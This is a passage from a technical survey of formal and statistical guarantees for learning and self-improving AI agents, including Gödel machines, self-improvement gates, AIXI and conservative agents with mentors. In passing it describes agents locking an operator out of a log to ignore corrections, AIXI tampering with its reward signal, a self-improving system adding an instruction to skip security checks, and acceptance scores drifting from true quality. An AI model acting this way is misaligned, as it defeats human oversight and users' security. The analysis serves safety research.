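An agent in an unknown environment can't learn every temporal-logic goal with a guarantee. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) require that, for any ε and δ, the algorithm has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it can't depend on the unknown transition probabilities. They prove that an algorithm can meet these requirements in every environment exactly when a fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula.

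Their proof uses two environments. In one, action A has a small chance p of leading to the goal, and action B has the same chance of leading to a trap. Otherwise nothing happens and the agent can try again. In the other environment, the actions are reversed. Until the agent has seen a move to the goal or the trap, it can only guess which environment it is in. Learning "eventually goal" therefore requires at least

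log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand, and 1.6 billion if p is one in a billion. Since the agent doesn't know p, no fixed number of samples is enough. The same environments defeat "never enter the trap", so the limit applies to safety properties too. A deadline solves the problem because, when p is tiny, neither action is likely to have any effect before the deadline, and a wrong guess costs almost nothing.

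Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms and found that they needed many more samples as p fell. They identify four ways around the theorem:

- use a goal with a deadline
- let the algorithm report the best ε it can guarantee, which may be 1 and therefore meaningless
- supply facts about the environment, such as its smallest nonzero transition probability
- relax the meaning of the formula, for instance by discounting the future

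Yang and colleagues conjecture that relaxed goals of the last kind are learnable. The 2026 shielding tool uses the strongest form of the third option, because it starts with a complete model. A search with a verifier can do the same, but a model estimated from samples may omit a rare transition.

### How synthesis goes wrong

The easiest failure to notice is an *unrealisable* specification, which no design can meet. If the limit for the ten-step machine were 0.9%, even the all-careful plan would not meet it. In a game, the solver can produce a counter-strategy for the environment that defeats every design. For example, if the water tank's outflow could reach 3 litres per second, the environment could drain the tank even with the valve open.

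Alur, Moarref and Topcu say in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* that first specifications are often unrealisable, in many cases because they assume too little about the environment. They propose adding assumptions automatically. Assuming that the outflow never exceeds 1 litre per second would repair the tank's specification, but Bloem and colleagues warn that a system synthesised by their method can behave arbitrarily once an assumption fails. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* argues that a good system should then still fulfil its guarantees as well as possible.

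Assumptions also let an agent satisfy a specification *vacuously*, as the machine that disabled its alarm did. If an agent has to act on an operator's corrections only while she keeps reading the log, it can lock her out of the log and then ignore her corrections. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* reports that synthesis tools often produce strategies that block an assumption, and adds a requirement to rule them out. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* shows how to locate the cause in the specification, and *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (2024) gives a method for synthesising controllers that never prevent an assumption from holding.

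A specification can contain parts that have no effect. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found that such parts are common in published benchmarks and that removing them can make synthesis much faster. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes one test, which is to alter part of the specification and check whether the system satisfies the altered version. If it does, the original part may have had no effect. A missing requirement can be just as harmful. Without the fairness guarantee, for example, the bus controller would not have to serve any device.

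The last common failure is that the model becomes too large. With 40 yes-or-no variables, there are about 10^12 possible states, and N² is about 10^24. Methods that handle whole sets of states at once often do better, but they can also slow down quickly, as the growth from seconds to 21 hours for the bus controller shows.

Grouping designs that behave alike can help more. A thousand-step version of the machine has about 10^301 plans but only 1,001 possible numbers of fast steps, so a search could still solve it quickly. This works only if the order of the steps makes no difference. If the machine heated up during fast work and became more dangerous, two plans with the same number of fast steps could have different chances of harm, and the search would also have to track the temperature.

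## Searching over programs and accepting improvements one at a time

Synthesis needs a finite model small enough to compute with. A capable agent will probably be a long program acting in a world with no such model, so a search for one has to consider programs of every length, many of which never stop. The search therefore needs a rule for dividing time among the candidates. If it improves an agent gradually instead of finding a finished one, it also needs a rule for accepting changes.

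### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method for problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of l bits a fraction 2^−l of the total time, so each extra bit halves a program's share. (The shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.) Whenever a program prints an answer, the search checks it, and it stops at the first correct one.

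Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the cost. If some program of l bits solves the problem, the search takes at most

2^l × (the program's running time + the time to check its answer)

The table shows this search time for a solution that runs for 1,000 steps on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. It excludes the time for checking.

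| Length of the program | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10^9 | about one second |
| 40 bits | 10^15 | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 10^21 | about 36,500 years |

Sixty bits is less than eight characters of text. A computer a thousand times faster would extend the search by only ten bits.

A search for aligned agents could use this method by running programs that each print a design and a certificate, then checking each pair with the verifier. This improves on listing designs by length because a short program can print a long design that has a simple pattern. For example, a plan for the thousand-step machine is a list of 1,000 choices, but a program for "two fast steps, then 998 careful ones" is much shorter. The search still could not, in practice, find a long design without such a pattern.

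### Hutter's search over proofs

Levin search checks a single answer, and a program that gives one right answer may give wrong ones later. Trying out agents is even less informative. Schmidhuber (2003) points out in *Gödel Machines* that measuring a policy's performance over a learner's whole life would use up that life, so the learner could test only one policy.

Hutter's algorithm therefore looks for proofs about programs. It starts from a formal specification of a function f, which can simply be a slow program that computes f. Given an input x, it runs three processes side by side:

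1. With 10% of the time, it writes out all possible proofs, shortest first. It keeps each proof that some program computes f correctly on every input within a stated time bound.
2. With another 10%, it calculates those time bounds for the input x, giving shorter programs and bounds more time, as in Levin search.
3. With the remaining 80%, it runs the proved program with the lowest bound so far, for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, until a program finishes.

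For any program that provably computes f within a time bound t(x), the total time is at most

5 · t(x) + d · (the time to compute t(x)) + c

The repeated doubling can make the third process take up to four times as many steps as necessary, and it gets only 80% of the time, so the factor is 4 / 0.8 = 5. Apart from the other two terms, the algorithm takes at most five times as long as the fastest program with a proof, even though nobody knew that program in advance.

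The constants d and c don't depend on x, but they are enormous, and Hutter calls his bounds on them "tremendous". The constant c is roughly 40 · 2^(n+1) · n² times a further constant, where n is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 100 bits, or about twelve characters, this is about 10^36 steps.

A search for an aligned agent would require proofs that a program meets the specification, instead of proofs that it computes f. The algorithm favours fast programs, so if the specification contained only prohibitions, the search would select a program that does nothing.

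### The Gödel machine

Hutter's proof searcher never changes, so it can't reduce its own constants. Schmidhuber proposed a machine that can rewrite any part of its program, including its proof searcher, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He called it a Gödel machine because Kurt Gödel's self-referential formulas inspired it.

The machine starts with an ordinary policy for acting in the world and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The proofs start from axioms that describe

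- how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the costs of actions and the rewards attached to certain inputs
- what is known about the environment, such as a set of possible probability distributions
- arithmetic, probability and the handling of text
- the initial contents of the memory, including the machine's own program
- the utility function, usually the expected sum of rewards from now until the end of the machine's life

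The searcher runs *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. A proof technique can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so it can't insert a false step. The searcher divides its time as in Levin search, except that a technique's share can follow any initial probability distribution, not only one based on length. If a good distribution gave the right 1,000-bit program a probability of one in a million, the slowdown factor would fall from 2^1000 to a million. Using language models to propose designs can be seen as an attempt to supply such a distribution.

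A rewrite goes ahead when the searcher has proved a *target theorem*:

utility if the machine switches to the new program at time t₁ > utility if it doesn't

The time t₁ is slightly in the future, because checking and switching take time. If the machine finishes the check before t₁, it hands control to the new program, which may then replace everything else.

Schmidhuber proved in his global optimality theorem that, if the axioms are consistent, every such rewrite has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. This follows because a machine that doesn't switch goes on searching, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the value of every rewrite it might find later.

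For example, suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns 1 unit an hour. It finds a rewrite that earns 2 units an hour but deletes the proof searcher, so switching now earns 200 units in total. If the searcher would have found a program earning 3 units an hour after another ten hours, waiting earns 10 + 270 = 280. The target theorem is then false, and the machine should wait. If the rewrite keeps the searcher, switching now earns 20 + 270 = 290, so the machine should switch.

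The theorem calls a rewrite "optimal" relative to what this particular searcher would otherwise go on to find, judged by this particular utility function, rather than relative to all possible programs. A slow searcher therefore makes it easier for a mediocre rewrite to qualify. The result also requires the axioms to be true, not just consistent. For example, a false axiom saying that people always answer within an hour may contradict none of the others, but a machine could use it to prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

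A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof takes too long to find. It may often fail to find a proof, since the target theorem concerns the machine's whole future, including its own search. Schmidhuber replies that the machine needn't calculate the utility of either rewriting itself or continuing to search. To accept a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine, for example, it may only have to prove that the rewrite saves more time than it takes to make. Still, he later acknowledged in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that no practical Gödel machine existed yet.

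### A specification in place of the utility function

The global optimality theorem holds for any formally specified utility function. One could therefore assign a utility of 1 to every future that meets an alignment specification and 0 to every other future, so that expected utility equals the probability of compliance. But once a machine is certain to comply, no rewrite can have a higher expected utility, so it never changes again. Schmidhuber also describes a variant that accepts rewrites of equal utility (≥ instead of >). With this utility function, the variant would accept any rewrite that stays compliant, even one that leaves the machine useless. A better condition would require proof that the new program meets the specification and is more useful than the old one.

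A Gödel machine needs proofs only for its rewrites, not for its first policy. A rewrite that reduced the chance of a disaster from 10% to 9% could qualify as an improvement. For an alignment guarantee, people would also have to prove that the first program meets the specification, including while it searches. If every rewrite then preserves compliance, a machine whose proof search fails keeps running a compliant program and only misses a chance to become more useful.

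A specification can also remove an incentive to tamper with rewards. In one of Schmidhuber's example axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two specific input bits are both 1. If the machine can interfere with the device that sends those bits, it may be able to prove that doing so is useful. A specification about the outside world wouldn't reward that interference, but the axioms would then have to describe that world accurately.

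A Gödel machine may replace its utility function if the change is better by the old function's standard. Under the equivalent rule for specifications, a machine would adopt a new specification only if it provably still meets the old one. That proof must also cover every later rewrite, which is difficult because, by Löb's theorem, a consistent machine can't in general prove that whatever it proves is true.

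### Why no gate accepts exactly the improvements

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a more general arrangement, in which an automatic gate receives a current program p and a proposed replacement q and always returns a verdict. The gate could be a proof checker, a test suite or a language model that reviews code. Ideally it would be sound, accepting only improvements, and complete, accepting all of them.

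Their main example uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually prints 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let p be a program that prints 0, so that its score is 0. For any gate, Moser and colleagues construct a program q that does the following:

1. Run the gate on the pair (p, q).
2. If the gate accepts q, print 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, print 1.

The program q has to refer to its own text, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

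| Verdict on q | Score of q | The gate's error |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | It accepted a change that is no improvement |
| Reject | 1 | It rejected an improvement |

The gate is wrong either way, so no gate that always stops is both sound and complete. The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and ranks at least one program above another. Moser and colleagues accept that, for a fixed p, the result is close to Rice's theorem. They add an explicit program that exploits the gate.

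No search procedure can be guaranteed to find even one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one, if it must also always stop and never return a proposal that isn't an improvement. The procedure receives p and the code of a mechanism that lists the proposals. For any procedure that always stops, Moser and colleagues construct a list whose first entry is a new program q and whose other entries are all p. This q runs the procedure on its own list, prints 0 if the procedure chooses q, and otherwise prints 1. If the procedure chooses q, then q is not an improvement. If it doesn't, q is an improvement, and the procedure has missed the only one on the list.

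Randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate tosses coins and is wrong with probability at most 1/3 on every pair. Since it stops after every sequence of tosses, there are only finitely many sequences for each pair. An ordinary program could run the gate on all of them, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if that is at least 1/2. This program would always be right, which is impossible.

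Keeping the gate secret makes it harder for someone to write the bad program, but the program still exists. The proposer may also learn from past verdicts to predict which programs the gate will accept. The theorems cover only fully automatic procedures, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person.

A gate can still be sound, for example by accepting only proposals that come with a valid proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many improvements. A procedure can list every pair of programs that has a proof, but no procedure can list every true improvement, because the old program may score 0 only because it runs forever.

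When a program can't be certified, a search can often use a substitute. For example, a sound gate has to reject the first q, but it can accept the one-line program "print 1", which behaves identically. The theorem about searching covers even lists written to defeat the procedure, but the people running a search can write their own lists.

### A time limit, and a score that drifts

Moser and colleagues restore both guarantees by limiting the search to B proposals, a fixed number of steps to generate each one, and T steps to run it. A program now scores 1 only if it prints 1 within T steps. The search runs each proposal for up to T steps and returns the first that beats p. The self-referential trick no longer works because q would have to run the whole search inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so q times out and scores 0.

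The method extends to agents that interact with an environment, if the number of steps is fixed, there are finitely many possible actions and observations, and the probabilities and rewards are fractions that a program can calculate. But the search then has to work through every possible sequence of observations. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 sequences.

The guarantee covers only the limited score, and repeated updates can improve that score while making the program worse. Suppose there are ten tasks. The true score counts the tasks a program eventually gets right, while the gate counts only those it gets right within T steps. Each new version below answers one more task quickly but no longer answers another that the program used to answer slowly.

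| Version | Quick right answers | Slow right answers | Wrong answers | Gate's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every update meets the gate's criterion for acceptance, but the final version solves half as many tasks as the first. No program in the chain refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. Moser and colleagues recommend checking occasionally with a longer limit, which would reveal this loss but not one that appears only after the longer limit. If people have no use for an answer that arrives after T steps, the gate's score is the true score and nothing of value is lost. A time limit is therefore safest when people need answers within it, not when it only saves computing time.

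The problem also occurs in practice. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Song and colleagues in which a system's acceptance scores could rise while outside measures of correctness fell.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Most current self-improving systems replace proofs with tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, a new tool might help one language model and hinder another, and nobody can derive the effect from axioms.

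Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent changes the code but not the model. Starting from one simple agent, the system repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent study the logs of its own test results and propose a new feature.
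3. Have it add the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the best agents go on to a total of 200.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of changes to open-source Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added more precise editing tools and had begun making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The improvements also carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. A single run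 of the search on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Step 5 doesn't require an improvement. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, the results were worse. They were also worse when the original agent made all the changes, so the agents' improvements to themselves did help. A search for aligned designs could likewise keep unproven designs in a sealed archive as starting points and require a proof only before anyone uses a design.

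The reported gains may be inflated because the system picks the best of many noisy scores. If 80 agents each had a 40% chance of solving any task, the best score on 60 tasks would typically be about 55%. The Polyglot results are consistent with this effect. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent's score hardly changed.

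Zhang and colleagues ran all the agents in isolated environments with time limits and reported no sign of harmful behaviour. They warn, however, that repeated selection could amplify misalignment if a benchmark leaves out safety.

Later systems differ in what they can change and how they choose. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rates an agent by a measure that covers all its descendants. The system in *Self-Harness* (2026) lets a fixed model edit the code around it, and accepts an edit only if performance does not drop on either the tasks that prompted it or a set of held-out tasks. It improved results in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

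Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents can also rewrite its procedure for making improvements. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno added tasks involving untrusted website credentials to the system's benchmark. The system responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further improvement on a clean benchmark. Checking only the latest change would miss such an inherited flaw.

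### How risk adds up

If each accepted change has a 5% chance of being a mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 changes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Keeping the total risk to 5% would require a risk of only about 0.05% per change, because 100 × 0.05% = 5%. Adding the risks never understates the total, even if the mistakes aren't independent.

A statistical test limits the chance that a worthless proposal passes, so a limit on total risk has to cover every proposal tested, including those that fail. To hold the total risk to 5% over 10,000 proposals, each test needs a significance level of 0.0005%.

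Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, build a gate around such a budget. For an unlimited series of tests, they can give test number k a level of

5% / (k · (k + 1))

The first test has a significance level of 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the hundredth 0.0005%. The levels add up to no more than 5% however many tests are run, so if every test is valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve the expected score is at most 5%.

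One of their tests works like a series of bets. It starts with 1 unit of money and compares the old and new programs on fresh tasks. Each time, it stakes a fixed share of its money, say half, on the new program. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, a loss halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the new program is no better, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The gate accepts the change when the money reaches that amount. If α is 5%, the target is 20 units, which takes eight wins in a row. If α is 0.05%, the target is 2,000, which takes 19. The gate can check the total after every task without increasing the risk of accepting a program that is no better.

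A stricter significance level is therefore practical, but small improvements take many comparisons to confirm. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a simpler test, under which 1,800 comparisons are enough for an 80% chance of confirming a gain of ten percentage points at the 5% level, and about 3,240 are enough at the 0.05% level. For a gain of one percentage point, both numbers are a hundred times larger. By comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine tested even its most promising SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks.

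In a numerical experiment with 2,000 runs, a gate that relied on eight quick comparisons accepted at least one worthless change in 76.5% of runs. The statistical gate accepted none and reached a slightly higher final score, 77.7% compared with 75.8%, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. On a stricter version of the problem, the quick gate made no mistakes either, so the extra comparisons gained nothing. Wu and colleagues also applied the statistical gate to changes to an image classifier. It accepted a first change, which raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 confirmation draws, and rejected a second, which had seemed to add 0.4 points during development but showed no gain on fresh draws.

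*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies a similar budget to language-model agents. On 52 coding tasks, its methods raised the number solved from 29 to 34 with one model and from 24 to 28 with another. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences of four or five tasks could be partly luck.

Wu and colleagues' guarantee requires that the system can't modify the test, the test data or the record of how much of the budget it has used, whereas a Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof checker. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) lists verifiable guarantees for self-modifying code as an open problem, since agents can easily bypass plain-text safety rules over long tasks. The kind of task also has to stay the same. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) assumes in part of its analysis that users' requests don't depend on which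 agent they have, but people will probably give harder work to a better agent.

For alignment, the test's main weakness is that it measures an average. A change that improves a thousand ordinary tasks and causes one disaster in a million can pass, and Wu and colleagues say that their result doesn't limit catastrophic losses. A proof can rule out such a disaster within its world model. Proofs from the same axioms also share the risk that those axioms are wrong. If that risk is 1%, it is still 1% after 100 proofs, whereas 100 independent risks of 1% would give a 63% chance of at least one failure. But if the axioms are wrong, all 100 proofs may fail, and finding more proofs from the same axioms won't reveal the error.

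## Proving safety properties of idealised learning agents

A search has to establish the safety of each program it considers. Some researchers instead write a learning algorithm by hand and prove that it has some safety property in every environment of a broad class, whatever it learns. A search could start from such an algorithm and use the theorem as most of its certificate. But the theorem covers only that exact algorithm, which may need far more computing power than anyone has.

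### AIXI

The usual starting point is AIXI, a model of a learner with unlimited computing power that Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. It assumes only that some program could simulate its environment. It therefore considers every computable world model ν and, as *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes, weights each by 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is again the length of its shortest program. The weighted predictions add up to a mixture, ξ:

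ξ(e₁ … eₙ | a₁ … aₙ) = Σ over all ν of 2^−K(ν) · ν(e₁ … eₙ | a₁ … aₙ)

A model that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight, but it catches up after ten observations if it assigns each of them twice the probability that the other does.

If AIXI's life ends at step m, its action at step t is the one that maximises

Σ over eₜ, max over aₜ₊₁, Σ over eₜ₊₁, …, max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ of (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₜ … eₘ | history, aₜ … aₘ)

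Each sum averages over what the environment might do next, and each maximum is a later choice that AIXI will make after seeing it.

Schmidhuber notes that AIXI is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This does not guarantee that AIXI will eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Researchers once conjectured that it would, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites proofs that a badly chosen prior can prevent this. For example, if the prior gives great weight to models in which any unfamiliar action leads to disaster, AIXI may never try such an action and so never learn that those models are wrong.

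AIXI is also incomputable. Hutter's computable variant, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the expected total reward. AIXItl accepts a program only if it has found a proof that the program never overestimates this reward, and at each step it follows the accepted program with the highest estimate. This takes about t · 2^l steps per action, on top of the initial search for proofs. With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, that is about 10^36 steps. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes existing approximations of AIXI as still impractical.

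None of this makes AIXI aligned. Like the Gödel machine, it will tamper with the device that sends its rewards if it expects more reward that way, and more computing power would only make it better at tampering. Rewarding only what people approve of doesn't prevent tampering, because "reward follows approval" and "reward follows the signal on this wire" predict the same data until AIXI can reach the wire.

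In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter remove AIXI's reward channel and have the agent maximise a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations, including histories that end. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility as closely as desired. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. For instance, if stopping at step n is worth 1 − 1/n and never stopping is worth nothing, it is always better to stop one step later.

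This lets people state a much wider range of goals, but the utility still depends on what the agent observes. An agent that values seeing a clean room through its camera could put a photograph of a clean room in front of the lens.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, change the choice rule so that the agent avoids disasters nobody has described to it. Their agent has a mentor, such as a person, who can choose an action in its place. At each step it does the following:

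1. Rank the world models by their current probability, and keep the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fraction β.
2. Find the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these models. That reward is its pessimistic value.
3. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculate how well the mentor would do in that world.
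4. Ask the mentor to act if this beats the pessimistic value by a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise follow the pessimistic policy.

Suppose four world models have probabilities of 70%, 22%, 6% and 2%. A familiar action is worth 0.5 in all of them, while a new one is worth 0.9 in the first two and 0 in the other two. With β = 90%, the agent considers only the first two models and prefers the new action. With β = 95%, it also considers the third and chooses the familiar one.

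The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be a model that is identical to μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No evidence can distinguish the two before E happens. As long as μ_E is among the models the agent considers, any policy that immediately causes E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or, if every option has a value of zero, asks the mentor.

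It remains to show that μ_E stays on the list. Bad luck can lower the probability the agent gives to the true model, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. Until E happens, the probability of μ_E rises and falls in proportion. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the chance of the agent ever being the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / (starting probability of μ_E)

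The agent also learns to do at least as well as its mentor in the long run, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. It does more than imitate the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one gives twice as much reward as the other, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

The agent must be extremely pessimistic. Suppose a long period under the mentor's control has raised the probability of the true model μ to one half, and describing E takes 20 more bits, making μ_E about a million times less likely than μ. To keep the risk below 1%, β must be within about five billionths of 1. An agent that takes such unlikely models seriously may ask for help for a very long time, and Cohen and Hutter give no finite bound on how long.

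They say the agent is tractable only when the model class is very simple. Approximation is particularly risky here because μ_E never predicts better than μ and takes more bits to describe. A program that saves time by discarding redundant models would probably discard μ_E, but the proof depends on keeping it.

The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the models and that a program can recognise E, within a time limit, from the agent's record and its next action, though people needn't know how to write that program. But the agent can't distinguish bad events from good ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would also avoid being the first to cure a disease. Once the mentor has caused an event by mistake, the guarantee no longer covers it. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent respects precedent, which is weaker than alignment but doesn't require anyone to define human values.

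### Learning to avoid traps

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) gets finite bounds on *regret*, the difference between the expected reward of the best policy and that of the agent, by assuming a much smaller class of environments. Regret is hard to limit if the environment contains traps, states from which the agent can never recover the lost reward, because an agent that doesn't know which action leads to a trap can't find out safely.

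Kosoy's agent can *delegate* by letting an advisor choose the action. The advisor must be "ε-sane" in every state, meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the long-term value, and it takes an optimal one with probability greater than ε. An advisor that chooses randomly among harmless actions can meet this condition, so the agent still has to work out which actions are best.

The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor, and then repeats these steps:

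1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, and follow its best policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it is safe under all of them, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. If not, delegate.
3. Update the probabilities after every step, and discard any hypothesis that becomes too unlikely.

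If the agent's planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on its average regret per step falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows about tenfold. The bound also limits the chance of falling into a serious trap but doesn't eliminate it, because the agent may discard the true hypothesis by bad luck.

This algorithm can run on small problems, but its guarantee is weak unless the horizon is very long. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and five actions, ε is 0.1, and a recoverable mistake loses about nine steps' worth of reward. Even if the unspecified constant in Kosoy's formula were 1, the bound would not fall below 10% of the maximum reward until the horizon reached about 3.5 trillion steps, or over 100,000 years at one step per second. The algorithm may perform much better than the bound guarantees.

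The analysis covers Markov decision processes with finitely many states and a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. If an engineer drops hypotheses to save time, the agent may treat a fatal action as safe. The assumption about the advisor is also strong, because it covers every state, including states where the agent has deceived or threatened the advisor. Kosoy proves that the agent will do nearly as well as the best policy for a given reward function without making many irreversible mistakes, but that policy may be harmful if the reward function is wrong.

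### Planning against a set of possibilities

Cohen and Hutter's agent and Kosoy's agent both need the true world to be among their hypotheses. That is implausible if the world contains people and machines as complicated as the agent, some of whom try to predict the agent. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, replaces exact hypotheses with partial ones. A partial hypothesis might be that an action succeeds between 30% and 70% of the time, with no assumption about how the rate varies within that range. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected reward in the worst case that its beliefs allow.

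New evidence can change which hypothesis is the worst case, and the agent might then abandon a good plan halfway. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by continuing to count the value of outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. Suppose a branch worth 10 units has a 40% chance under one hypothesis, and an observation then rules that branch out. The agent adds 0.4 × 10 = 4 units to the value of that hypothesis, and doesn't rescale the remaining probabilities separately for each hypothesis as Bayes' rule would. Its later comparisons then agree with its original plan.

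In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. In one test, two slot-machine arms pay 1 unit at unknown rates, between 30% and 70% for the first and between 40% and 80% for the second. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 units per pull, even if the first arm would pay more often. This is the correct choice if an opponent sets the rates. The agent's advantage over Bayesian agents in this test depends on giving them extreme priors, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would have led to the same choice.

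A second test shows the downside of caution. One arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the first arm occasionally loses 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the action with the highest expected reward.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
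|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had a hundred times the regret of the Bayesian one. A regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times.

The agent can also represent a world that responds to its policy. In a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open box containing $1. The closed box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy, though it knew all the rules in advance.

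Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only problems whose state doesn't change and that involve few hypotheses, and its regret grows in proportion to time. Kosoy's theoretical work has better bounds. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), she proved that an agent can learn partial hypotheses about slot-machine problems with regret that grows slowly, but left open whether this could be done efficiently. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy extended the bounds to some problems with changing states, again without an efficient algorithm.

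Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, now have one for a special case. In each round the learner chooses an arm, and an adversary chooses any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows. The learner competes with the reward that the best arm guarantees. For the arms with ranges of 30–70% and 40–80%, that is 0.4 per round. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

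1. Maintain an estimate of which average outcomes are possible for each arm.
2. Choose the arm with the best worst case, with a growing bonus for outcomes far outside the estimate, so that the learner is optimistic about what it hasn't yet seen.
3. Play that arm until its average outcome strays too far outside the estimate, then enlarge the estimate and choose again.

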